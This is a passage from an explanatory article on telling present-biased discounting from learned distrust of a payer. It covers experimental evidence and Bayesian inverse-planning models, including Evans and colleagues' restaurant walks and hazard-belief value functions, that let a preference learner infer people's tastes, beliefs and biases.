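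| First two the same, final choice different | 21% | 20% | A person whose circumstances changed unexpectedly |
| All three different | 21% | 27% | A person affected by several causes, or by error |

Only eight of the 176 students answered exactly as a present-biased discounter would, and nine answered exactly as a hazard learner would. Allowing for differences of one step on the list, the numbers are eight and seven. Many students in the second and third rows had planned to be less patient in the future, which neither explanation predicts.

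The small number of hazard learners is weak evidence of how common they are elsewhere, because Halevy had done much to prevent doubt about payment. The students attended the class every week anyway, and in the first experiment he let some of them see classmates being paid before they made their own choices. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the classmates who went first.

The average student also did not become more patient, although someone who was learning to trust the experimenter should have. In the first experiment, the average amount students required to wait a week instead of taking $100 immediately rose from $103.68 to $104.92 over the four weeks. Halevy suggests that some students may have expected to miss classes near the end of term, which would make later payments riskier. Others may have needed cash. Of the 37 students who turned out less patient than they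 had planned, 18 had refused to wait for any amount on at least one of the lists that began with an immediate $100.

A field study could examine the need for cash more directly. Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, worked with 240 adults from farming households in rural Nigeria. Each participant divided ten vouchers between an earlier and a later date. A later voucher was worth 200 naira (about $1.24 at the time) and an earlier one between 100 and 200. Participants made three such divisions:

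- between tomorrow and one month from now
- on the same day, between two and three months from now
- two months later, between the same calendar dates as in the second division, which were now tomorrow and one month away.

The last division came as a surprise. The interviewers showed participants their earlier plan and let them change it.

About 44% of the participants changed their plan, but 24% both changed it and had given different answers to the near and distant questions on the first day. Only 10% did both in the direction present bias predicts, so counting every changed plan as hyperbolic discounting would have greatly overstated how common it was. Another 19% gave different answers on the first day and then kept their plan, as a hazard learner would, though this group includes people who had planned to be less patient about the distant dates. Distrust is an unlikely explanation, because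 the research team already visited these households every week and no participant mentioned it when explaining their second choice.

Money troubles explain some of the changed plans. Janssens and colleagues identified participants who had little access to informal credit and had lost more than 80% of their wealth between the two rounds. In this group, 47% became less patient than planned without having shown present bias on the first day, compared with 18% of the others. These people may have planned sensibly and then run short of money. However, the earliest payment came the day after the choice, so participants whose present bias applied only to same-day rewards would not have shown it.

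### New information can explain most changes of plan

A cash shortage is only one kind of news that can change a plan. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, ask which patterns of revision a time-consistent person could never produce. For a choice between two options, the only such pattern is one where the later ranking always reverses the earlier one. If the person sticks to the plan even rarely, some account of what they learned in between will fit the data. The same is true of longer lists of options if the person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it, and the researcher knows the full original ranking.

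Suppose that in nine months out of ten, a small expense makes $60 on day 30 worth $5 more to a person than $80 on day 40. In the tenth month, a bill with a late penalty falls due on day 40, which makes waiting worth $50 more than taking the $60. On day 0 the person does not know which kind of month it will be. The average advantage of waiting is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 5 = $0.50, so they plan to wait. By day 30 they know which kind of month it is, and they take the $60 nine times in ten without any present bias.

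This is consistent with Saito's result, which concerns only the news that a promise has survived. That news raises the value of both payments in the same proportion, while news about bills or hunger can raise the value of only one of them.

Strack and Taubinsky apply the argument to a well-known experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, whose results look like present bias but could also come from time-consistent people. About half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only 20% did when they could choose again on the day, and most of the switches were towards the unhealthy snack. Suppose everyone is time consistent and has a 20% chance of having overeaten on any given day. People who have overeaten prefer the healthy snack by 5 units of satisfaction, and otherwise they prefer the unhealthy one by 1 unit. Someone who doesn't know a week ahead how they will feel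 chooses the healthy snack, since 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people don't know and the other 62% do, then 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50%, choose the healthy snack in advance. On the day, only the 20% who have overeaten choose it, and everyone who switches moves towards the unhealthy snack.

Estimates of β are just as fragile. In another of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, a person plans to divide a task equally between two dates but on average does only 45% of it on the first. They fit the data under various assumptions about what the person learns and when, and about how quickly effort becomes unpleasant. Their estimates of β range from 0.15, an extreme present bias, to 8.17, an extreme bias towards the future. The date on which someone finishes a task has a similar weakness as evidence.

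If such news rarely mattered, the same people should change their plans in the same way each time. Strack and Taubinsky cite a study of food choices in which the correlation between a person's revisions on two occasions was only 0.2 to 0.33. They calculate that stable differences between people would explain only 4% to 11% of the variation. News could explain much of the rest, though this does not rule out present bias among the people in the study.

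Even if a person always reversed their plans, that would not prove present bias. Strack and Taubinsky's definition of time consistency requires people to judge correctly how likely each future situation is. Someone who always underestimates how short of cash they will be could also reverse every plan. That person would need better forecasts rather than a commitment device.

### Putting a price on the options

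Strack and Taubinsky's proposed remedy is to ask how strongly people prefer an option as well as which one they prefer. The researcher asks in advance, and again at the time of the choice, how much money the person would give up to get their preferred option. The money is due at a later date, so it is not itself an immediate temptation. If the person is time consistent, the amount they give in advance must equal the average of the amounts they give later, because they already took every possible situation into account.

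In one example, a person would pay $1 in advance to get a healthy snack rather than an unhealthy one. On the day, there is an 80% chance that they would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead, and a 20% chance that they would pay $5 to get the healthy one. The average price they would pay for the healthy snack on the day is then 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20. This is less than the $1 they would pay in advance, so they are not time consistent, although a record of their choices alone would not have shown it.

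The same method applies to the dated pair. Suppose the price comes out of the person's own savings a year from now, whether or not the payer survives. On day 0 all the payments are in the future, so a beta-delta discounter with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 would give up as much as $20 to get the $80 rather than the $60. On day 30 the $60 is immediate, and they would give up as much as $40 of next year's money to take it, so their price for waiting has gone from $20 to −$40.

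The hazard learner would pay $1 on day 0, the difference between $16 and $15. On day 30 they would pay $4 if the payer is still solvent, which has a 25% chance, and nothing otherwise. The average is $1, as time consistency requires. Researchers who left out the cases in which the payer defaulted would see the price rise from $1 to $4 and might wrongly conclude that hazard learners are time inconsistent.

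The method works only if the money used for the price keeps the same value to the person between the two dates, and if that value does not depend on which option they get. The researcher must also know how the person values different amounts of it. Strack and Taubinsky consider these conditions plausible for small sums due well after the choice, and for experiments in which people state how much work they would do for pay that arrives later. They are much less plausible when the sums are large and people's finances are unstable. If a farmer has lost most of their savings since the first interview, next year's money may also have become more valuable to them, and the researcher could no longer tell from a change in price whether the farmer was present-biased or just poorer.

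## Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases from actions

The tests described so far rely on asking people well-chosen questions, often twice. A preference learner usually has less information, perhaps only a record of what someone did, from which it must infer their tastes, beliefs and biases together. Evans and colleagues showed how to do this with imaginary people who walk through a small town to find lunch. Earlier models had inferred preferences together with false beliefs. Evans and colleagues added time inconsistency, which can lead a person along exactly the same route as a false belief.

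### The model of the person

In this model, a person in state s chooses an action a, such as a step north. The state includes the person's position and which restaurants are open. U(s, a) is the utility, or satisfaction, that the action brings at once. Choices follow the Boltzmann model:

C(a; s) ∝ e^(α × EU(a; s)),

where EU is the expected utility of the action and everything that follows it, and α again sets how reliably the person picks the best action.

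Economists use almost the same formula but interpret the randomness differently. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists usually assume the person always picks the best option, and that choices look random only because the observer doesn't know everything the person knows. On this reading, someone who usually waits for the $80 but once takes the $60 may have had a bill to pay that day rather than made a mistake.

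Discounting enters through a delay d, which counts how many steps ahead the person is looking:

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)].

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the person's next action, and E is the average over what may happen. Whenever the person actually acts, d is 0.

To work out this value, the person has to predict their own next action, and this is the only point at which naive and sophisticated people differ:

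- A naive person predicts a′ from C(s′, d + 1). They assume that their future self will still measure delays from today.
- A sophisticated person predicts a′ from C(s′, 0). They know that their future self will measure delays from its own present.

The person may also be unsure which state they are in. They hold a belief p(s), a probability for each possible state, and update it by Bayes' rule after an observation o:

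p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s).

Someone who is 90% sure that a shop is open will plan on that basis until they see the closed sign, when their probability that it is open falls to zero. The expected utility of each action is an average over the states that the person still considers possible.

### Two walks to lunch

The town has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. Alice sets out along the shortest route to the cafe, turns off just before she gets there, and eats at D2. This is a poor route whichever place she likes best, because D1 is closer to her starting point. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids D2.

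The same tastes can produce both walks. For example, suppose a donut is worth 10, a meal at the cafe is worth 18, and k is 1 per step. The short route to the cafe passes a corner one step from D2 and three steps from the cafe.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 6 | 10/7 = 1.43 | |
| D2 | 7 | 10/8 = 1.25 | 10/2 = 5.00 |
| Cafe, short route | 9 | 18/10 = 1.80 | 18/4 = 4.50 |
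| Cafe, detour | 11 | 18/12 = 1.50 | |

Alice is naive. At the start she prefers the cafe to D2 by 1.80 to 1.25, and she assumes that she will still prefer it at the corner. When she gets there, the donut is worth 5 and the cafe 4.50, so she stops for the donut.

Beth is sophisticated and foresees this. She would end up at D2 if she took the short route, so that route is worth only 1.25 to her. The detour is worth 1.50, which is also better than going straight to D1.

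Evans and colleagues give each restaurant two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later. A donut shop can then bring pleasure first and regret afterwards, which makes it especially tempting when it is nearby.

### The joint posterior

To learn from such walks, the learner considers many possible people. Each is a combination θ of five components: a belief p(s), a utility function U, a discount strength k, a noise parameter α and a type Y. The type determines whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination after the learner has seen a sequence of actions:

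P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

Evans and colleagues compute this by enumeration. They restrict each continuous quantity to a limited set of values and go through every combination. For each one, they solve the person's planning problem, multiply together the probabilities of the steps the person took, and multiply the result by the prior P(θ), which treats all values within fixed limits as equally likely. They then rescale the results to sum to 1. They run the calculation in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models, which lets them describe each kind of person in a short program.

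The result is a joint posterior, which gives probabilities for combinations of tastes, beliefs and biases. The combinations matter because each component constrains the others. From Alice's walk, the learner infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, or she would not have set out for it. But she can't value it so much more that she could have walked past D2. With the numbers above, the cafe must be worth between 14.3 and 20.

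A learner can't infer the value of the cafe from Beth's walk without also inferring k, the strength of her discounting. If k is 1, the detour makes sense only if the cafe is worth between 17.1 and 20. Below that range she would go to D1, and above it she could take the short route without giving in. If k is 2, the range is 17.7 to 23.3. More data does not always help, since Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour can leave a hyperbolic discounter's preferences too uncertain for a learner to identify the best policy.

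Now suppose the noodle shop, which lies on Beth's detour, is closed, and the learner doesn't know whether Beth knew. Another possible explanation for her walk is that she wanted noodles, found the shop closed and went on to the cafe. In the posterior, her belief about the shop and her taste for noodles depend on each other. Had she been confident that the shop was open, her walk would be most likely if she liked noodles a lot, but if she thought it was closed, the learner can't tell from her walk whether she likes noodles.

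A learner that assumed Beth knew everything would miss this explanation and might offer her help with temptation when all she needed was the shop's opening hours. The two explanations predict different walks on a day when Beth can see from the start that the noodle shop is closed. She would still take the detour if she were avoiding temptation, but not if all she wanted from it was noodles.

### When the most frequent choice is not the preferred one

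Evans and colleagues also consider one person on three different maps. The person eats at a donut store on two of them and takes the detour to the cafe on the other. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the person prefers the cafe, whereas a learner that counted choices would conclude that the person prefers donuts. The detour is strong evidence that the person was trying to avoid donuts, while someone who prefers the cafe might still eat donuts when they can't avoid the temptation. On one of the maps a road is closed, and a sophisticated person who can't avoid passing a donut store may as well go straight to the nearest one.

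A probability of 0.59 is not far from even, and it rises if the researchers assume that very noisy choices are less likely. Without time inconsistency, the model infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as a random error, which makes its predictions of the person's next choice very uncertain.

Leaving a bias out of the model can also make a person seem not to care about something. In *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a companion paper from 2015, Evans and colleagues imagine someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper within eight days and never does. Doing the work lowers the person's utility by 1 once, then raises it by R on each remaining day. Each day the promise goes unfulfilled lowers it by a tiny amount.

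A person who did not discount would do the work promptly if R was above about 0.17, since the benefit would arrive on six days. But a naive person with a k of 1 per day will make the promise and then put off the work every day for any R between about 0.4 and 1, because doing it tomorrow always looks better than doing it today. A learner that rules out discounting therefore infers that the person cares very little about helping, and must also assume a lot of noise to explain why they promised at all. The model that allows for discounting infers a higher but still low value of R.

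### What people made of the same walks

Alice is fictional, so she has no real preferences to check the model's inferences against. Evans and colleagues instead ran three experiments in which they asked people to explain the walks and compared their answers with the model's inferences.

In the first, 120 people judged either Alice's walk or Beth's. They had already seen the same person go to the cafe twice and knew that the person had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice's walk, the explanations were temptation, a wish for variety, a preference for donuts and the distance to the cafe. For Beth's, they were avoiding temptation, a wish for variety, a liking for long walks and an interest in trying the noodle shop. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved temptation for both walks.

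In the second experiment, people saw only one walk and did not know whether the walker was well informed. 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, with the noodle shop now closed. They wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted into temptation, false belief, preference and other. False beliefs and preferences now scored higher than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known that D1 was open, or she might have liked D2 better.

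The model and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring categories for each walk, a modest success given that there were only four categories and few explanations fell under "other". The difference between the experiments is more informative for a preference learner, because temptation came first only when people already knew what the walker liked and that ignorance was not the reason for the route.

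In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three maps on which the walker chose donuts twice and the cafe once. 27 of them (54%) inferred that the walker preferred the cafe, close to the model's 59%. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which already includes an even split, and the usual formula gives about 14 for a sample of this size. The experiment therefore doesn't show that most people would infer a preference for the cafe, but it does show that many people don't simply count choices, because anyone who did would have answered donuts.

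### Why temptation scored lower

Evans and colleagues explain the result of the second experiment by noting that time inconsistency can account for the walk only if the person's tastes fall within a narrow range. The model scores an explanation by averaging the probability of the observed walk over all the tastes the person might have. An explanation that works for many tastes therefore scores higher than one that works for only a few.

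The earlier numbers can illustrate this. Suppose a donut is worth 10, and the cafe and the noodle shop could each be worth anything from 0 to 40 with equal probability. Leave out noise, and compare two people who might have taken Beth's detour past the closed noodle shop:

- **A sophisticated person with k = 1 who knows that the shop is closed** takes the detour only if the cafe is worth between 17.1 and 20. The probability of this is about 7%.
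- **A person who does not discount and believes that the shop is open** takes it whenever they like noodles best and the cafe second. The probability of this is about 28%.

The walk is therefore four times as likely under the false belief. But this does not make the false belief four times as probable, because the calculation leaves out how common each kind of person is. Suppose half of all people are sophisticated discounters, while only one in ten wrongly believes that the shop is open. Then 3.6% of all people would be sophisticated discounters who take the detour, and 2.8% would be mistaken noodle lovers who take it, so temptation is the better guess. The model's scores in the second experiment also leave out how common each kind of person is, so they measure how well each property explains the walk, not how probable it is that the walker has it.

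The advantage of false beliefs as an explanation also depends on the situation. In the running example, a person takes the $60 if they think the $80 has less than a 75% chance of arriving. A trusting person with beta-delta discounting and δ = 1 takes it if their β is below 0.75. If the learner initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, both for the person's estimate of that chance and for β, the choice is equally probable under doubt and under present bias. The restaurant results are therefore no reason to favour doubt over present bias when someone takes the $60.

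### Larger worlds and language models

Enumeration works only in very small worlds. Ten possible values for each of the two utilities at three restaurants already give a million utility functions, before the learner varies the person's beliefs, discounting or noise. Inverse reinforcement learning can handle far more data if it doesn't try to separate all these causes. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application they know of, a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

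Another obstacle is having to write a model of each new situation by hand. Since 2025, several systems have used language models to do this. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a written description into a small program that represents the world and the person in it. A separate program then uses Bayesian inference to estimate the person's goals, beliefs, rewards and costs. *AutoToM* (2025) also chooses which mental states to include and revises that choice as it works.

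A language model can also estimate how likely each action would be if a given hypothesis about the person were true. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tries this in a setting much like that of Evans and colleagues. A person passes up an open Chinese restaurant and walks on until they can see a Japanese one. They find it closed and return to the Chinese restaurant. The sensible inference is that they like Japanese food best and thought the Japanese restaurant might be open.

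The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o produce 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes and start with equal confidence in each. At every step, GPT-4o estimated the probability of each possible move under each hypothesis, and the method combined these estimates using Bayes' rule. It gave the correct order of preference a probability of 48.4%, compared with 1.2% when GPT-4o answered directly. Two other prompting methods made GPT-4o more confident that the person liked Chinese food best, which is what the person ended up eating. The results show that separating the inference into steps can prevent a learner from mistaking the final choice for the preferred one. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so they don't show how well current models would do without the extra steps.

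These systems have made more progress with beliefs than with biases. Ying and colleagues assume that people keep their beliefs consistent with what they see and pursue their goals efficiently. Their model has no variable for discounting, so it would have to attribute Alice's turn towards D2 to her tastes, her beliefs or noise. Gelpí and colleagues' method is more flexible, because a language model could generate the hypothesis that Alice gives in to temptation near a donut store. But the probabilities would then come from the language model's estimates rather than from a discount function, and the researchers tested only hypotheses about food preferences.

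*Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, a 2026 paper, notes that later inverse planning models allow for other human limitations, including people who search only a few steps ahead, make partial plans or fail at what they attempt. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer what a driver tends to overlook. In their simulation, a driver who ignores a patch of ice drives straight over it, just as someone who believed the road was clear would.

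Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to infer each driver's biases from 125 drives. They could estimate a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that drivers usually pay attention to parked cars despite the bias, so the bias has little effect on their driving. The method also assumes the driver's goals are known, so it doesn't yet infer preferences and biases together.

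Another difficulty is that people change as they learn. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person already chooses approximately optimally, which is a serious limitation when the person is still learning to do so. They study people who start out choosing badly and improve with experience, and prove that an observer can infer such a person's preferences under some conditions but not others.

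### What the restaurant model leaves out

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they took only a first step, and say later work should prioritise more realistic settings and a standard other than human judgement for evaluating the inferences. More computing power would help less with the second problem. If people tend to see temptation where there is only ignorance, a model that matches their judgements will make the same mistake. Ten years later, Ying and colleagues still use human judgements as their standard, arguing that this kind of reasoning has no objectively correct answer.

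For telling doubt from present bias, the restaurant model's most important gap is that the people in it have no beliefs about whether a promised reward will still be there in ten days. They can be wrong about whether a restaurant is open, but they find out as soon as it comes into view. Applied to the $60 choice, the model could explain it by noise or by a k above 0.033 per day, but not by distrust of the payer. A person who took the $60 because the payer seemed close to bankruptcy would look like a hyperbolic discounter. The same equations could represent this distrust if the state included whether the payer is still solvent, and models with an explicit hazard make that addition.

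## Adding a belief about hazard to the model of the person

A preference learner that treats a person's distrust as part of their discount function makes no mistake on the first day, because distrust and discounting give the same values then. It makes mistakes later, once the payer's survival has changed what the person believes. To represent that change, the model of the person needs a belief about hazard as well as a discount function, and time must be measured from a different starting point in each.

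### Restarted and running clocks

Suppose a person chooses at time t and a reward is due at time s, both measured from the day of the first offer. A present-biased person gives the reward a weight of D(s − t), which depends only on the remaining wait. A hazard learner also takes into account how long the promise has lasted, and gives the reward a weight of S(s)/S(t), the chance that the promise lasts until s given that it has lasted until t.

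In the running example, the discount function D(t) and the survival function S(t) are both 1/(1 + 0.1t). On day 30, a payment due on day 40 has a weight of D(10) = 0.5 if the clock restarts that day, and S(40)/S(30) = 0.8 if the clock has been running since day 0. The two clocks would give the same weight if the person knew that the hazard rate was constant, because exponential survival is memoryless.

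A person's belief about hazard is separate for each payer and changes with how long they have known that payer, so a learner has to record who made each offer and how long the person has known them, as well as the amounts and dates.

### Exercising or going home

Skalse and Abate's gym example shows the difference in a plan with several steps. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. The person weights a value t steps away by 1/(1 + t). A second person has no time preference but suspects that the gym's training course will fold, and gives it a 1/2 chance of lasting one step and a 1/3 chance of lasting two. If it folds, there is no further effort and no benefit. Both people value the whole plan at 1 at the start, so both buy the membership.

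| Point of view | Weight on exercise | Weight on benefit | Value of exercising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either person at the start | 1/2 | 1/3 | −8 + 10 = +2 |
| Restarted clock, after buying | 1 | 1/2 | −16 + 15 = −1 |
| Running clock, after buying | 1 | 2/3 | −16 + 20 = +4 |

Going home is worth 0, so the present-biased person goes home and the doubter exercises. The doubter has seen the course last one step, and so now puts the chance that it will last another step at 2/3, up from 1/2.

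The running clock leads to the same actions as Skalse and Abate's resolute policy, which always maximises value as measured at the start. Measured then, exercising is worth 2. The running clock divides the value of every option by the 1/2 chance of getting as far as the gym, which raises the value of exercising to 4 but leaves the order of the options unchanged. Because the actions are the same, an assistant that sees someone exercising at the gym can't tell whether they are a resolute discounter acting against their present wishes or a doubter who wants to exercise.

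### Planning when the expected hazard falls

A person on a running clock may act differently in the same situation depending on how long they have been in it. The agents that Fedus and colleagues built can't do this, because their policies depend only on the current state. Schultheis and colleagues therefore make time an input to the value function. In discrete steps, their equation is

V(x, t) = max over u of { R(x, u, t) + [S(t + 1)/S(t)] × E[V(x′, t + 1)] }.

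Here x is the current state, u the action, R the immediate reward and x′ the next state. The ratio is the chance of surviving one more step.

The equation can be used to work backwards through a plan. In the gym example, the benefit is worth 30 when it arrives. One step earlier, exercising is worth −16 + (2/3) × 30 = 4, and at the start the plan is worth −1 + (1/2) × 4 = 1, as before. Working backwards fails if the clock restarts after the purchase. Exercising is then worth −1, which would make the plan worth −1 + (1/2) × (−1) = −1.5 at the start, but the person valued it at 1. A model of a present-biased person therefore has to track what they want now separately from what they will want later.

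As the steps become very short, the equation turns into

h(t) × V(x, t) = max over u of { R(x, u, t) + ∂V/∂t + M(x, u, t) },

where M is the average rate at which V changes because the action moves the person to other states. The left side is the value that the person expects to lose per unit of time because everything may end. It must equal what they gain per unit of time from rewards, from the passage of time and from movement. For a Gamma hazard belief, h(t) = a/(b + t), so the expected loss shrinks as the person survives. If the hazard is known and constant, and the rewards and the way the world responds don't depend on the date, ∂V/∂t is zero and the value depends only on the state.

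Schultheis and colleagues solve the equation with a neural network. They pick states and times at random and adjust the network until the two sides match.

Tasks that could go on forever restrict which hazard beliefs the model can use. Someone who expects $1 a day for as long as the payer lasts values this income at b/(a − 1) dollars. With a = 2 and b = 20 that is $20, but the value grows without limit as a approaches 1. Schultheis and colleagues therefore require a to be above 1, which excludes the exact hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), where a = 1. The value of a single payment, such as $80, stays finite without this restriction.

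### Two simulated people who become more patient

In the first of Schultheis and colleagues' two simulated tasks, a person with a steady income can spend it for an immediate reward or invest it in an account whose interest rate drifts randomly. The person's hazard belief has a = 3 and b = 1, so the expected hazard falls from 3 per unit of time at the start to 1.5 after one unit. The person spends at first and later switches to investing, unless the account is already full.

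In the other task, a person moves along a line from −1 to 1, and moving carries a small penalty. Positions at 0.5 or further right give a reward of 0.5 per unit of time, while the far left end gives up to 3. The expected hazard starts at 5. The simulated person first goes right for the small reward, stays a while, and eventually crosses to the large reward on the left.

Both people become more patient the longer they survive. Schultheis and colleagues call this a preference reversal, but present bias produces the opposite reversal. Neither person breaks a plan, because someone with this hazard belief can foresee the switch from the start. When the researchers replaced the uncertain hazard with a constant one of 3 or 5, the simulated people's preferences stayed the same throughout.

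### Inferring a hazard belief from a change of action

At the moment a person switches actions, the old and new actions must be equally good. Schultheis and colleagues use this to infer the person's belief about hazard. For each candidate pair of a and b, they calculate the values of the two actions at every observed switch, square the difference, and add up the squares. They choose the pair with the smallest total.

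The same idea applies to the $60 choice. Suppose that every day the payer offers a choice between $60 now and $80 in ten days. On day t, a hazard learner with a = 1 and b = 10 values the $80 at 80 × (10 + t)/(20 + t). This value reaches $60 on day 20, so the person takes the early payment before day 20 and waits for the $80 after it.

One switch does not determine both parameters. A person with a = 2 and b = 44.6 switches on day 20, just like the person with a = 1. But if the later payment is $70 instead of $80, the person with a = 1 switches on day 50 and the person with a = 2 on day 80. The learner therefore needs to see when the person switches for different offers.

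Schultheis and colleagues tested their method on simulated switching times with random noise added. They compared 121 candidate pairs in the investment task and 225 in the line task, and the total was small for pairs near the true one. This shows that the method can find a belief the researchers put into the simulation, but they had not yet applied it to people.

The method also assumes that the learner knows the rewards and that the person always chooses the best action. If someone starts to wait for the $80 because they got a pay rise and no longer need cash, the learner will conclude that they have come to trust the payer.

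A learner may also need months to distinguish a present-biased person from a confident doubter. The present-biased person takes the $60 every day and never switches to waiting. With a = 5 and b = 50, the doubter also takes the $60 until about day 119, so a learner that stopped watching on day 100 would see no difference between the two.

### Hazard as a belief about what happens next

Other researchers already infer people's beliefs about transition models, and a belief about hazard is a special case of these. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. In the hazardous world of Fedus and colleagues, it includes the chance that the process ends. At λ = 0.1 per day, a solvent payer has a 90.5% chance of being solvent tomorrow and a 9.5% chance of defaulting. A person's doubt about the payer is a belief about this transition.

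Economists often assume that people's beliefs about transitions are accurate, an assumption known as rational expectations. In the $60 example, this assumption would rule out mistaken doubt about the payer. If the payer is reliable, the learner would have to attribute the choice to the person's tastes or to a bias.

Inferring beliefs is easier when the learner knows what the person wants. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated professional tennis players' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning. The researchers could reasonably assume the players wanted to win, so they could attribute differences in serving to beliefs.

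In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watch a person perform tasks with known rewards and look for the transition model that best explains the person's actions. They then use that model to infer what the person wants in new tasks. In a simulated grid world, this method recovered accurate rewards from a person with false beliefs about how their actions worked, while a standard learner that assumed accurate beliefs did not. Another learner, which tried to infer rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

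A single task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs, even when its reward is known. If someone always heads for the same target, one possible explanation is that they believe every action leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks and favour beliefs close to the truth.

Reddy and colleagues also tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, and their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. Their system worked out where each player expected an action to take the craft, then chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

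The help worked, but the players may not have believed the game was slower than it was. They might have known how fast the craft would fall and reacted too slowly. They took 18 actions per minute without help and 84 with it. Reddy and colleagues assume that false beliefs caused the errors, and they set aside biases in planning. A learner that did the same with the $60 choice would classify every present-biased person as a doubter. Their method also assumes that the belief stays fixed, while a hazard learner's belief changes every day.

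Other researchers have tried to do without tasks whose rewards are known. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers two hypothetical people who share a goal but disagree about how a robot can best achieve it. They choose differently between short stretches of robot behaviour, yet the paper's method recovers the same reward function from both sets of choices.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate rewards and believed transitions together from a record of actions. They point out that a learner may then be unable to separate a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs about getting it. To reduce this problem "to some extent", they use a prior with an adjustable setting for how accurate the person's beliefs are likely to be. If the setting is high and the payer is reliable, the learner will tend to explain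 the $60 choice by tastes, for much the same reason as under rational expectations. They mainly wanted to train controllers for simulated robots that perform well with limited data, and good results on their tests of this do not show that the method can tell what a person believes.

### The combined model

A model that can represent both explanations needs both clocks. Suppose a person at time t considers a payment x due at a later time s. Its value to them is

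u(x) × D(s − t) × S(s)/S(t),

where u is the satisfaction they get from money, D is their discount function and S is their survival function. In the beta-delta form with a Gamma hazard belief, this becomes

u(x) × βδ^(s − t) × ((b + t)/(b + s))^a.

An immediate payment of x is worth u(x). The remaining parts of the model are the noise parameter α and the planner type, naive or sophisticated. Both types foresee how the payer's survival will change their belief about the hazard. They differ only in that the sophisticated type also foresees that its future self will measure delays from its own present, and the naive type does not.

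The learner then infers all the parts together, as in the restaurant model. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula for inferring a person's goal together with the whole history of their beliefs, where each action depends on the belief the person held just before it. For a hazard learner, the history adds little complexity, because a, b and the number of days the payer has survived determine the belief on every date.

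The combined model can represent people with both doubt and bias. For example, a person might have Sozou's hazard belief with k = 0.1, a δ of 1, and a β of 0.8, which is about average for money. The table shows what $80 in ten days is worth to this person, who can instead have $60 immediately.

| Date of the offer | Doubt and bias | Bias only, with payment guaranteed | Doubt only |
|---|---|---|---|
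| Day 0 | $32.00 | $64 | $40 |
| Day 30 | $51.20 | $64 | $64 |

The person takes the $60 on both dates. They also break their plan for the dated pair. On day 0 they value $60 on day 30 at $12 and $80 on day 40 at $12.80, but on day 30 they prefer the $60. A learner that allowed only for pure doubt or pure present bias would classify this person as present-biased. It would miss that a guarantee would persuade them to wait on either date, while curing the bias would change their choice only on day 30.

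### Updating after one choice

The simplest use of the model is to compare the hyperbolic discounter with the hazard learner. Suppose the learner starts with even odds between the two and sets α to 0.1 per dollar. The probability that a person waits is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.1 × d)), where d is the value of the later payment minus $60.

On day 0, both people value the $80 at $40, so each has a 12% chance of waiting and an 88% chance of taking the $60. Because these chances are the same for both, observing the choice leaves the odds between them even.

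When the payer offers a new pair on day 30, the discounter still values the $80 at $40, but the hazard learner values it at $64.

| Choice on day 30 | Probability for the hazard learner | Probability for the discounter | Probability of the hazard explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for $80 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.60/(0.60 + 0.12) = 0.83 |
| Takes $60 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.40/(0.40 + 0.88) = 0.31 |

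Waiting is stronger evidence than taking the $60, because waiting would be a large mistake for the discounter, while taking the $60 costs the hazard learner only $4 in expected value. If the person faced the same choice three times, with independent errors, and waited only once, the probability of the hazard explanation would be 0.51, close to its starting value.

A later question is more informative. By day 90 the hazard learner values the $80 at about $73, so taking the $60 then would lower the probability of the hazard explanation to 0.20. The result also depends on how reliable the learner thinks the person's choices are. With α at 0.5 per dollar, taking the $60 on day 30 would lower that probability to 0.11, and waiting would raise it to over 0.99.

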